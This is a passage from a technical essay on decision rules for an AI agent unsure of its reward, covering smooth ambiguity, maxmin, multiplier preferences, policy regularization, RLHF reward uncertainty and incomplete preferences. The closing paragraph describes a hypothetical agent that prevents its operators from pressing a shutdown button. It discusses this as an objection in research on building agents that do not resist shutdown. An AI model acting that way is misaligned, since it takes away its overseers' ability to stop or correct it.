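A concave φ now produces Ellsberg's pattern for both urns. The effect is stronger for labels because their chances are more spread out. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out the first and last columns, which changes μ but not φ. If the bettor learns the exact composition, only one model remains and the rule becomes expected utility.

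Epstein had anticipated this answer and objected that, if the label urn existed only in the bettor's mind, enlarging the models this way would make the assumption about second-order acts impossible to refute. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that the assumption can be tested when there are two physical urns, and that a model need not be testable in every setting.

The reply works for the urns, but it depends heavily on how the models are listed. Suppose an agent gives R1 and R2 equal weight, applies φ to each with θ = 20, and so chooses B. Its designers then tell it that they picked the true reward by tossing a fair coin. By the reply's reasoning, the coin is ordinary risk, so the agent should average the two rewards before applying φ. A and C would then be worth 50. A program that always applies φ to each candidate separately would still choose B, which is the behaviour Epstein objected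 to. The rule separates belief from attitude only if it averages over known odds before applying φ and over unknown odds afterwards.

### How smooth and maxmin agents differ

Epstein's other thought experiment has two independently filled urns of red and blue balls. Suppose each urn is equally likely to be 20% or 80% red, so a bet on red from either urn has a winning chance of 0.2 or 0.8. If a coin toss decides which urn to bet on, the overall chance is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter. The worst case is still 0.2, so the coin toss has no value under maxmin, but it has value under a concave φ because it reduces the spread of possible chances. Epstein finds it more natural to be indifferent to the coin toss. Klibanoff and colleagues compare the coin toss to spreading money over independent investments, and cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen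 and Mukerji that found a link between ambiguity aversion and a preference for this kind of mixture.

The rules also differ near a constant option. Suppose the agent can divide a budget between B and C, with scores in proportion to spending. A maxmin agent with weights from 0.2 to 0.8 spends everything on B. A smooth agent with equal weights and θ = 20 spends 23% on C, and at θ = 1 it still spends about 1%. Moving a small share ε from B to C raises the mean by 10ε and adds a variance of 900ε², which is negligible compared with the gain when ε is small enough. Epstein counts maxmin's sharper caution in its favour because it helps explain some puzzling behaviour in asset markets. Klibanoff and colleagues regard this caution as separate from ambiguity aversion. The smooth rule assumes that a small departure from the safe option is nearly harmless, and for an agent it matters whether that is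 true.

### Recovering belief and attitude from choices

Choices among ordinary options do not always determine μ and φ. If φ is linear, for example, any two beliefs with the same average produce the same choices. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, show that ordinary options are enough when the models are identifiable, meaning that some observable fact would almost surely reveal the right one. For example, endless draws from an urn, with each ball put back, would almost surely reveal the urn's composition.

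Denti and Pomatto's main axiom weakens the sure-thing principle and independence together. The smooth rule is a sum over models, so if two options have the same results under one model, that model's term cancels when they are compared. The sure-thing principle therefore still holds for events that concern which model is right. Denti and Pomatto use the events that satisfy it to work out the person's models, and then recover μ and φ. This avoids the assumption about second-order acts that Epstein criticized. However, their theorem requires a belief that gives no single model positive probability, so it does not cover a short list such as R1 and R2. It could apply to a continuous range of rewards, such as all possible penalties for lava, if something observable would settle which penalty the designers wanted.

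In *Identification of smooth ambiguity*, Polemarchakis, Selden and Song (2025) ask what can be inferred from an investor's purchases. One of their methods uses an asset whose payoffs have the same probabilities under every model. How the investor divides money between that asset and a riskless one depends only on attitude to risk, so φ must be found from other purchases. Such conditions matter because, in one of their examples, two investors with different attitudes to risk buy exactly the same assets. Someone testing an AI agent could similarly begin with gambles whose payoffs are the same under every candidate reward.

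Once μ and φ are known, the agent updates μ on new evidence by Bayes' rule and leaves φ unchanged. However, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that the agent keeps to its plans only under a special condition.

### Learning an attitude from experience

Designers could also let an agent learn how to respond to ambiguity instead of giving it a φ. In the DeepMind paper *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) tried this with meta-learning, which trains an agent with memory on many related tasks. Standard meta-learning produces agents that maximize expected reward and are neutral about ambiguity.

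Their agents chose between two urns of ten marbles. Green marbles were worth 1, white 0 and red −1. The researchers first trained 20 agents separately on these colours. The agents' estimates should agree on familiar urns, but they diverge on marbles of a new colour, so their spread measures unfamiliarity. Another agent, the meta-policy, received only the mean and standard deviation of the estimates for each choice. Its training also included blue marbles, which the other 20 had never seen. Blue was worth −1, 0, 1 or 2, depending on the version.

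The test introduced yellow marbles, which were new to every part of the system. The agent could choose an urn of white marbles, which were always worth 0, or an urn that might contain yellow ones. When blue had been worth −1, the agent increasingly avoided the uncertain urn as the number of yellow marbles rose. When blue had been worth 1 or 2, it increasingly chose that urn. Agents showed the same pattern when they had to discover the contents over 20 draws.

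In a gridworld where grey marbles were new, agents with bad past experiences of novelty picked up fewer grey marbles than agents with good experiences. The agents with bad experiences also collected slightly fewer of the valuable green marbles, because they had more marbles to steer around.

These agents may have learned a belief about unfamiliar marbles rather than an aversion to ambiguity. If unfamiliar marbles were always bad in training, an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would also expect yellow ones to be bad. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe how to distinguish the two by swapping the values of the winning and losing colours. Someone who only believes that the unknown urn has too many losing marbles should then prefer it, while an ambiguity-averse person should still avoid it. Their experiments on ambiguity do not include this swap, but they do show that the response to novelty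 depends on the novelties in training. An agent that has met mostly harmless surprises may therefore be incautious when it meets a dangerous one.

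## Variational and multiplier preferences: caution around a reference reward

Maxmin divides weightings into plausible and implausible ones. An agent whose set runs from 0.2 to 0.8 takes a weight of 0.8 on R1 as seriously as a weight of 0.5, but ignores a weight of 0.81. Variational preferences put a price on each weighting instead. The agent considers every weighting p, adds a cost c(p) to the option's expected utility under p, and goes by the lowest total:

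V(f) = min over p of [Σ p(s) u(f(s)) + c(p)]

A weighting with a high penalty rarely gives the lowest total, so it rarely affects the choice. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini proposed this rule in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (2006). They interpret u as the agent's attitude to risk and c as its attitude to ambiguity.

The penalty can be almost any convex function that is zero for at least one weighting. If it is zero inside a set C and infinite outside, the rule is maxmin over C. If it is zero for one weighting and infinite for all others, the rule is expected utility. Lower penalties make the rule more cautious, because more weightings can then give the lowest total.

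### The multiplier rule

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced the best-known cost function in 2001, for people who have a best guess about how the economy works but do not fully trust it. Their multiplier preferences start from a reference weighting q and charge for distance from it:

c(p) = θ R(p‖q), where R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/q(s)]

R is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q. A large θ heavily penalizes weightings that differ from q, so the agent relies mostly on q.

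Suppose q gives R1 and R2 equal weight and θ is 20. For option C, the totals are:

| Weight on R1 | Expected score of C | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 3.9 | 35.9 |
| 0.95 | 23 | 9.9 | 32.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9 | 33.9 |

The sum of the expected score and the penalty is lowest at a weight close to 0.95. Raising the weight from there to 1 lowers the expected score by another three points but adds four to the penalty.

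To find the exact minimum, write u(s) for the option's score under candidate s, and define a new weighting that shifts q towards the candidates with low scores:

p\*(s) = q(s) exp(−u(s)/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ q(s) exp(−u(s)/θ)

Taking logarithms gives u(s) = −θ ln Z − θ ln[p\*(s)/q(s)]. Substituting this into the total for any weighting p gives

Σ p(s) u(s) + θ R(p‖q) = −θ ln Z + θ R(p‖p\*).

Only the last term depends on p. It is zero when p equals p\* and positive otherwise, so p\* is the worst weighting and the minimum is

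−θ ln Z = −θ ln E[exp(−u/θ)],

with the expectation taken under q. This is the certainty equivalent from the exponential version of the smooth rule, so the two rules rank all options alike. An agent that fears its weights are wrong and an agent that trusts its weights but dislikes spread between candidates can be the same agent.

For C at θ = 20, the two terms of Z are ½exp(−1) = 0.184 for R1 and ½exp(−4) = 0.009 for R2, so the worst weighting puts 95% on R1. For A, it puts over 99% on R2. B scores 40 under both candidates, so its worst weighting is q itself and its value remains 40.

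Hansen and Sargent also proposed constraint preferences, a kind of maxmin that takes the minimum expected utility over all weightings within a fixed relative entropy of q. With equal reference weights, the set from 0.2 to 0.8 consists of the weightings whose relative entropy is at most 0.193. A multiplier agent with θ = 43.3 has the same worst weight on R1 for option C as a maxmin agent with this set, 0.8. But the multiplier agent adds a penalty of 8.3 to the expected score of 32, so it values C at 40.3 and narrowly prefers it to B. The maxmin agent values C at 32 and chooses B. A designer therefore cannot convert a set of weightings into a single θ that leads to the same choices in every decision.

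### When a variance penalty is legitimate

Replacing relative entropy with a squared distance gives a variance penalty. With the cost θ Σ q(s)[p(s)/q(s) − 1]²/2, the worst weighting is

p(s) = q(s)[1 − (u(s) − m)/θ],

where m is the option's mean score under q, and the minimum is m − σ²/(2θ). This works only if no candidate scores the option more than θ points above its mean. Beyond that, the formula for p(s) gives a negative weight.

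That explains why the variance shortcut valued A at −12.5 when θ = 20, even though A's worst score is 0. A's score under R1 is 50 points above its mean, so the shortcut put a negative weight on R1. If the weights can't be negative, the squared-distance rule values A at 10. Another reason to prefer relative entropy is that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in a companion paper on choices over time, found that multiplier preferences are time consistent and mean–variance preferences are not.

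### The axioms

Variational preferences satisfy the same axioms as maxmin except that a weaker condition replaces certainty independence. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, sets out the full list. Weak certainty independence requires that for all options f and g, all constant options h and k, and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

if αf + (1 − α)h ≽ αg + (1 − α)h, then αf + (1 − α)k ≽ αg + (1 − α)k.

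Swapping one constant for another never changes the ranking, but changing the share α may. At θ = 20 the agent prefers B, worth 40, to C, worth 32.9. If each option goes ahead only with a known chance of 10%, and the agent scores 0 otherwise, B is worth 4 and C about 4.8, so the ranking reverses. If the agent would score 1,000 rather than 0, it still prefers C by the same margin.

The agent is thus more cautious when more is at stake, which seems sensible for an AI system. It is not more cautious when it is poorer, and neither is a maxmin agent. The experiments in which people became less ambiguity-averse as they became better off therefore count against both rules as descriptions of people.

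Strzalecki proved that multiplier preferences are the only variational preferences that satisfy the sure-thing principle, given a technical continuity condition that matters only with infinitely many states. The sure-thing principle, together with the other axioms, makes the agent's value a sum over candidates, Σ q(s) φ(u(s)). Weak certainty independence means that adding the same number to every score cannot change the ranking, and, as in the smooth model, only linear and exponential functions φ allow this. So the agent can satisfy the sure-thing principle only with the measure of distance between weightings that multiplier preferences use, even though distances do not appear in the principle.

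The theorem requires at least three candidate rewards that matter to the agent. With only R1 and R2, the maxmin agent with weights from 0.2 to 0.8 also satisfies the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same score under R2, that agent prefers the one with the higher score under R1, whatever their shared R2 score is.

An agent that satisfies the sure-thing principle can still make Ellsberg's choices in the two-urn problem, because the known urn, like a roulette wheel, has known odds. If winning is worth 100 and losing 0, at θ = 20 a bet on the known urn is worth 50 and a bet on the unknown urn 13.7. In the three-colour problem, the agent cannot make the typical choices if the states are the colours, because every bet then pays a definite amount in each state. It can make them if the states are the urn's possible compositions, because the bet on red then offers a one-third chance of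 winning in every state, while the chance of drawing black varies. As in Epstein's dispute with Klibanoff and colleagues, the behaviour depends on which uncertainties the modeller treats as having known odds.

If every option has a definite score under each candidate reward, as A, B and C do, a multiplier agent chooses exactly like an expected-utility maximizer with the utility function −exp(−u/θ). A tester would therefore need to include gambles with known odds to tell whether the agent is cautious about its reward or about risk in general.

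### Doubting the forecasts and doubting their weights

The agent's reference weighting may combine several opinions, such as two equally credible forecasts that give R1 weights of 0.2 and 0.8. At θ = 20, the smooth rule gave C a value of 42.8 when its models were these two weightings, but 32.9 when they were R1 and R2 themselves. The first value is higher because that calculation takes each forecast's weights as given and applies caution only to which forecast is right.

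Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, studies agents who doubt both the individual forecasts and the weights on them. The parameter λ penalizes departures from a given forecast, and ξ penalizes departures from the weights. If both are 20, the value of C is 32.9 for any set of forecasts whose weighted average is one half. This is because the multiplier value of each forecast turns into an average of exp(−u/20), and averaging those averages gives the same result as averaging once under the combined weighting. With λ = 100 and ξ = 20, C is worth 40.2, just above B.

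Earlier work treated equal penalties as a convenient special case. Hashidate proves that they are the only case in which a single penalty and a single reference weighting suffice. With unequal penalties, the agent's effective caution depends on how much of an option's variance comes from disagreement between the forecasts. Suppose there is a third candidate, R3, and the forecasts agree about its weight but disagree about how to divide the rest between R1 and R2. If an option's score depends mainly on whether R3 is true, λ mostly determines the agent's caution about it. If R1 and R2 score the option differently, ξ has more influence. A designer who merges several forecasts into one weighting and applies one θ is therefore assuming that the forecasts deserve as much doubt as the weights on them. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) has a related condition for families of preferences,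 one for each statistical model. Its Uniform Misspecification Concern axiom holds exactly when the penalty coefficient is the same for every model.

An agent may also be unwilling to weight the forecasts at all. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give it a set Q of reference weightings and charge p for its distance from the nearest one:

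V(f) = min over p of [Σ p(s) u(f(s)) + λ · min over q in Q of R(p‖q)]

If λ is infinite, this rule is maxmin over Q, which protects the agent when it doesn't know which member of Q is right. A finite λ also protects it in case no member of Q is right. With Q running from 0.4 to 0.6, the maxmin agent values C at 44 and chooses it. At λ = 20, the value of C falls to 29.6 and the agent chooses B.

Even this rule cannot protect the agent from a reward missing from its list. Relative entropy is infinite when p gives weight to a candidate that q rules out, so the agent never considers such a p. If none of the candidates penalizes lava, no choice of λ or θ will make the agent avoid it. These penalties help when the weights are wrong, but handling a missing reward requires a longer list or a form of caution that does not depend on a list.

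### Staying close to a reference policy

One candidate for such caution is already common in reinforcement learning. A policy π gives the probability π(a) of each action a. Many training methods reward the agent for its score but charge it for departing from a reference policy π₀, such as the behaviour of an earlier model. In a single situation the agent maximizes

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)],

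where β is the strength of the penalty. The second sum is a relative entropy between policies.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, and Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that penalties of this kind are equivalent to a game about the reward. An imaginary adversary subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action, and the agent maximizes what is left. For the relative-entropy penalty, Brekelmans and colleagues find that the adversary may choose any Δ for which

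Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1.

The proof is short. Let ρ(a) = π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/β), so the numbers ρ(a) add up to at most 1. Rearranging gives Δ(a) = β ln[ρ(a)/π₀(a)], and the agent's expected loss is

Σ π(a) Δ(a) = β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/ρ(a)].

The last sum is never negative, because ρ adds up to at most 1. The adversary does best by choosing ρ = π, which makes the sum zero. Its worst perturbation is therefore Δ(a) = β ln[π(a)/π₀(a)], and the agent's expected loss equals the penalty. (Brekelmans and colleagues write 1/β for the strength written as β here.) In a task with many steps, the same limit applies in every situation.

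The limit forces the adversary to offset large reward cuts by raising other rewards. It can greatly cut the reward of an action that π₀ rarely takes, but cuts to the rewards of common actions soon reach the limit. The policy is guaranteed to earn at least the value of the penalized objective under any reward in the permitted set.

Suppose an agent has learned only R1, and its reference policy, copied from careful people, chooses A 1% of the time, B 90% and C 9%. The best policy has π(a) proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β). At β = 20, it chooses A 18% of the time, B 79% and C 3%, and the objective is 42.5. The adversary lowers A by 57.5 points and raises B by 2.5 and C by 22.5, so every option is worth 42.5 and the agent is indifferent among them.

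Would this agent be safe if the true reward were R2? Changing R1 into R2 lowers A by 100 points and raises C by 60. The limit then requires

0.01 exp(5) + 0.90 exp(0) + 0.09 exp(−3) = 2.39

to be at most 1, so R2 is outside the set. The policy earns only 34.1 under R2, less than 42.5. At β = 60 the same sum is 0.99, and R2 is just inside. The objective is now 39.5, and the policy earns 41.5 under R2. But it chooses A 3% of the time, B 91% and C 6%, which is almost what the careful people did. Most of its protection against R2 comes from copying them.

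Eysenbach and Levine's version has no reference policy. It gives the agent a bonus for the entropy of its policy, which is roughly how evenly it spreads its choices. They show that this is equivalent to facing the worst reward of the form r(a) − ln q(a), where q can be any policy. In their example, two levers give rewards of 2 and 1. The best policy pulls the better lever 73% of the time, and its worst-case reward is 2.31, which is higher than either lever's original reward. This is because −ln q(a) is never negative, so every reward of this form is at least as high as the original. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that such a policy is robust only to increases in reward.

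A uniform reference policy gives the same behaviour but a more useful guarantee. The adversary now lowers the better lever's reward by 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62, and the guarantee is 1.62. A later paper by Eysenbach and Levine reached the puzzling conclusion that stronger regularization may make policies less robust. With the reference included, this conclusion no longer follows, because a stronger penalty enlarges the set of rewards the guarantee covers.

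### Two different divergences

The multiplier rule and policy regularization both use relative entropy as a penalty, but the multiplier rule penalizes the adversary for moving the weighting over candidate rewards away from q, while policy regularization penalizes the agent for moving its policy away from π₀.

As a result, they can discount opposite options. Suppose R1 and R2 agree that a new vaccine programme is worth 100, but the reference policy almost never starts one. A multiplier agent values the programme at 100, since no reweighting of R1 and R2 can lower its score, but an agent with a policy penalty is reluctant to choose it. But if the reference policy often put up pictures of smiling faces, the policy penalty would do little to discourage option A, however much R1 and R2 disagreed about it.

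A policy penalty does not require a list of candidate rewards, so it can offer some protection against rewards nobody thought of. It penalizes behavior that is unusual under the reference policy, so the protection is only as good as that policy. An agent can also use the two penalties together.

### One cautious reward for each response

Training a language model from human feedback usually includes a policy penalty, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* adds caution about the reward. Its formula for one cautious reward per response, introduced with the different minimums, is the multiplier rule applied to the distribution of that response's possible scores r, with β as the price of relative entropy:

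r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The average and the minimum of several reward models' scores are the two limits of this formula. Subtracting λ times the variance from the average gives exactly the formula's value if the scores are normally distributed and λ = 1/(2β). Otherwise, it omits the later terms of a series.

The dropped terms matter when most reward models like a response and a few do not. Suppose eight models give it 80 and two give it 20:

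| β | Effective reward | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 68 | 68 |
| 20 | 48.6 | 53.6 |
| 5 | 28.0 | 10.4 |

At β = 20, the variance penalty is not cautious enough, because it gives the two low scores the same weight as equally distant high ones. At β = 5, it is too cautious, and the penalized score falls below the lowest score from any model. The paper still recommends the penalty as a default when there are only three to ten reward models, because anything more detailed than the variance is hard to estimate from so few. Even the variance has a relative error of about 71% with five models.

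The paper presents λ = 1/(2β) as a principled setting with nothing left to tune. This depends on using the same β for the policy penalty and for caution about the reward, and the paper says that the two "need not coincide". Tying them is awkward because raising β to keep the model closer to its reference policy also makes it less sensitive to disagreement among the reward models.

There is a further assumption in computing r̃ separately for each response. Suppose the agent acts in two towns, adds up the scores, and has R1 and R2 equally weighted with β = 20. The rule can apply to the total, or to each town separately with the results then added:

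| Actions in the two towns | Rule applied to the total | Rule applied to each town |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 91.3 | 46.6 |
| B and B | 80 | 80 |
| C and C | 53.8 | 65.8 |

The separate calculation rates the combination of A and C far too low, as the expected minimum did with the contractor. It also rates doing C twice too high, because it ignores that both projects would do badly if R1 is true. The rule for the total would choose A and C, while the separate rule would choose B twice.

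The two calculations agree if the errors in the scores are independent, because the expectation of a product is then the product of the expectations, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Independence is a reasonable assumption for random noise in scoring individual responses, but a poor one for candidate rewards, which are wrong in the same way about many responses. If all the reward models overvalue flattery, for instance, their errors will be correlated across every conversation in which flattery is possible.

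### Choosing θ

Strzalecki shows how to measure θ in people with Ellsberg's urns. The sure sum someone finds as good as a bet on the known urn gives their attitude to risk. The lower sum they find as good as a bet on the unknown urn then gives θ. The designers of an AI agent could reuse the question suggested for setting α, this time with equal weights. If they find a sure 20 as good as 100 under one candidate and 0 under the other, θ is about 30.5. With that θ, B is worth 40 and C about 37.

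θ is a number of points, so it has to change with the scale of the rewards. If the designers double every score, they also have to double θ to keep the same choices. The same applies if the agent begins to work on larger projects. A θ that allows a sensible amount of caution about one town may be close to maxmin for a thousand towns, if the agent adds up their scores.

Designers can also check θ by looking at the worst-case weightings it produces. Hansen, Sargent and their co-authors do this for economic models by using detection error probabilities, which measure how often a statistical test would fail to distinguish the worst-case model from the reference model. If the test would almost never fail, θ is too low, because the agent is guarding against a model that the data practically rule out.

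For this test, the designers would need a record of similar past cases in which they learned which kind of reward was right, because training examples that R1 and R2 fit equally well can't help tell them apart. For option C at θ = 20, the test would have to distinguish a 95% chance of R1 from a 50% chance. It would be wrong about 27% of the time with one past case and about 3% with ten. So θ = 20 could be reasonable for designers with almost no track record but too cautious for those with ten comparable cases, who could also use those cases to choose a better reference weighting.

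## Incomplete preferences and keeping to a default

Most of the rules so far give every option a value, so the agent can compare any two. An agent could instead leave options unranked when its evidence does not show which is better, and continue what it is already doing unless another option is clearly better.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule of this kind in 1986. The agent prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every plausible weighting:

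f ≻ g if and only if EU_p(f) > EU_p(g) for every plausible p.

Suppose the weight on R1 could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A beats B only if the weight is above 0.4, C beats B only if it is below two thirds, and A beats C only if it is above 0.5, so the agent has no preference between any two of them. If evidence narrows the range to 0.45–0.55, A is worth at least 45 and C at least 47. Both then beat B, but the agent still has no preference between A and C.

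An incomplete ranking does not always determine the agent's choice, so Bewley added an assumption of inertia, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2024), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, explain that f ≻ g then means the agent would choose f if g were the default. With weights from 0.2 to 0.8, an agent that is already running the street festivals or covering the town in smiling faces continues to do so.

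Bewley's rule and maxmin give up different parts of expected utility theory. Hill (2018) writes in *Decision under Uncertainty* that maxmin keeps the complete ranking but weakens the sure-thing principle, while Bewley's rule keeps the principle but drops completeness. Bewley's rule also satisfies independence, because expected utility under each weighting does. Mixing B and C evenly with A reversed their ranking under maxmin, but under Bewley's rule they are unranked both before and after the mixing.

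If every weighting is plausible, Bewley's rule works like the multi-utility ranking and needs no common scale for the rewards. It does need one once the agent rules some weightings out. With weights from 0.2 to 0.8, dividing R2 by four makes A better than B throughout the range, because even at 0.2 A is worth 20 and B only 16. The agent would then switch from the festivals to the smiling faces.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

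An agent without a status quo needs a rule for which options it may choose. Two well-known rules come from statistics and philosophy. Peter Walley's maximality permits an option unless another available option beats it under every plausible weighting. Isaac Levi's E-admissibility permits an option only if it is best under at least one plausible weighting. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares both with maxmin and several other rules.

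Suppose every weighting is plausible. A is worth nothing if R2 is certain, and C is worth only 20 if R1 is certain, so neither beats B under all weightings. B is therefore maximal, and an agent that started with B would keep it. Maxmin also picks B, but B is the only one of the three options that is not E-admissible, because at every weighting either A or C is worth at least 50. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, uses almost the same example, with two opposite bets worth 1 or 0 and a constant option worth 0.4.

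Whether an option is E-admissible depends on the whole menu. B is E-admissible against A alone and against C alone, but not when both are available, so pairwise comparisons could not reproduce the rule.

The agent would consider B a mistake whatever weighting it eventually settled on. That is a reason against B, but not a reason to choose A over C or C over A, and A could leave the agent 40 points worse off than B. Levi's theory allows further criteria, such as security, for choosing among the E-admissible options. If security means having the better worst case, Levi's agent chooses C.

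The two rules disagree about B only because the agent has to pick a single option. Walley proved that they permit the same options when the agent can also choose any mixture of options and the set of weightings is closed. Doing A with probability 3/8 and C with probability 5/8 has an expected score of 50 under either reward. This mixture beats B under every weighting, so B is no longer maximal. Whether B is maximal therefore depends on how the agent values randomizing between options. For agents that cannot randomize, *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2023) proposes a compromise in which the user sets how far a maximal option may deviate from E-admissibility.

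### From unanimity to maxmin

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, show that maxmin can fill the gaps in Bewley's ranking. They give the agent an objective ranking, written ≽\*, which can be incomplete, and a subjective ranking, written ≽^, which must be complete. A preference is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. The two rankings correspond to the uncontroversial and forced rankings that Frick and colleagues later used for alpha-maxmin.

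Two axioms connect the rankings. For all options f and g and every constant option x:

- Consistency: if f ≽\* g, then f ≽^ g.
- Caution: if g ≽\* x does not hold, then x ≽^ g.

If each ranking satisfies standard axioms, these two conditions hold exactly when the subjective ranking is maxmin over the same weightings that define the objective ranking.

Option C shows why. With weights from 0.2 to 0.8, it is worth between 32 and 68. It beats a sure 31 under every weighting, so by consistency the agent ranks it at least as high as the sure 31. It does not beat a sure 33 under every weighting, so by caution the agent ranks the sure 33 at least as high as C. The same reasoning applies to sure scores arbitrarily close to 32, so C's certainty equivalent is 32, its minimum. Under a stronger version of caution, the agent strictly prefers the sure score whenever the objective ranking does not favour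 the uncertain option. Gilboa and colleagues then need to assume only that the subjective ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. The preference for mixtures, usually an axiom in maxmin models, follows from the other assumptions.

Caution is harder to accept than consistency. Consistency only requires the agent to act on comparisons that it can already defend. Caution requires it to favour the certain option whenever there is any dispute, which Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge is extreme. *Objective rationality* (2016) explains that consistency lets both rankings share a utility function, while caution makes them share a set of probabilities. Accepting Bewley's rule does not commit the agent to maxmin, because without caution it could apply maxmin to a smaller set, or even maximize expected utility under a single plausible weighting.

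A weaker form of caution leads to less cautious rules. Cerreia-Vioglio (2011), in *Objective Rationality and Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, requires only that, for each sure score x, some sure score y is at least as good as every option that does not objectively beat x. For example, the agent can consider only the weightings within a certain relative entropy of a reference weighting and penalize each for its distance from the reference, as in multiplier preferences. With equal reference weights, a range from 0.2 to 0.8 and θ = 20, option C is worth 35.9 instead of 32, but the agent still chooses B.

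Caution in this sense favours constant options whatever the agent is already doing, while inertia favours the status quo even if its value is very uncertain. An agent already doing A switches to B under the cautious ranking but stays with A under inertia.

### A stricter test for leaving the default

In the twofold preferences of Echenique and colleagues, the new option's worst case has to beat the old option's best case:

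f ≻ g if and only if min over p in P of EU_p(f) > max over p in Q of EU_p(g).

P and Q are possibly different sets of weightings. A doctor might hold a new treatment to a higher standard than the usual treatment by judging it against a larger set P.

If both sets run from 0.2 to 0.8, an agent with B as its default will leave it for anything guaranteed to be worth more than 40, just as Bewley's agent would. The rules differ when the default's value is uncertain. Suppose the agent is doing A and could switch to A⁺, which is worth 10 points more under each reward: 110 under R1 and 10 under R2. Bewley's agent switches. The twofold agent refuses because A⁺ could be worth as little as 30 and A as much as 80, even though no single weighting gives both values. Echenique and colleagues prove that the only twofold agents that always prefer an option that is better in every state are expected-utility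 maximizers.

The twofold model is meant to describe people who find it hard to reason state by state. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do, but many people bid something else. A twofold bidder may stay with a bid that is too high because its best case is better than the worst case of bidding what the item is worth.

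A designer is unlikely to choose this rule for an agent that can compare options reward by reward, but could adopt it by accident. If a system stores only a range of possible scores for each option, it has no record of which reward produced which score. If it then leaves the default only when the ranges don't overlap, it is in effect following a twofold rule, and it will reject changes that would be improvements under every candidate reward.

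### Money pumps

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that an agent can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Let A⁻ be a worse version of A, worth 95 under R1 and −5 under R2. If every weighting is plausible, the agent prefers A to A⁻ but ranks neither against B. It might therefore swap A for B and then B for A⁻, ending with A⁻ when it could have kept A. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this kind to defend completeness as a requirement of rationality.

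Schervish and colleagues prove that an agent using maxmin, maximality or E-admissibility cannot be led to a sure loss by a set of bets if it strictly prefers each bet to not betting. Each such bet has a positive expected value under every plausible weighting, so their total does too, and it cannot be negative in every state. The result does not rule out the money pump, because the pump's trades are between options that the agent does not rank.

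Inertia blocks the pump too, since the agent never swaps A for B. But it can make the agent miss a gain. Suppose the only way to reach A⁺ is to switch to B first. An agent that looks only one step ahead refuses the switch and stays with A, although it prefers A⁺ to A.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) replies that the agent's preferences allow the bad trades but do not force it to make them. The agent can avoid them by following a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it refuses A⁻. If the agent's preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices, the policy never requires it to go against those preferences. The policy could force a worse choice only if it ruled out one option for being worse than A and left only another that was worse still. Every outcome of giving up A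 would then be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns a similar idea into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans and picks one it now finds acceptable, provided it did not earlier prefer another plan that is also acceptable now. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains, even when chance affects the results. In the last example, it would exclude keeping A at the start, because the plan leading to A⁺ is better. The theorems assume precise beliefs about the world, which suits an agent unsure only of its reward. Some also assume stable preferences, but evidence about the reward can change an agent's preferences partway through a plan.

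### What the memory costs

To predict what an agent with such a memory will do, we need to know its history as well as its preferences and present options. Suppose two agents are both running festivals and someone offers them A⁻. The one that has turned down A must refuse, while the one that never had the chance to do A may accept.

The policy can also fail when the agent cannot foresee its choices. Suppose the agent turns down A for B, the festivals then fall through, and the only remaining options are A⁻ and something worse under both rewards. Taken literally, the policy forbids both. The agent needs an exception for bad luck, and the designer has to make sure nobody can exploit it.

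John Wentworth raised a deeper objection in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. This matters because Thornley hopes to use gaps in an agent's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown. An agent that has no preference between earlier and later shutdown has no reason to give up anything to change when it is shut down. Wentworth worried that an agent might pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button and then stop its operators from pressing it.

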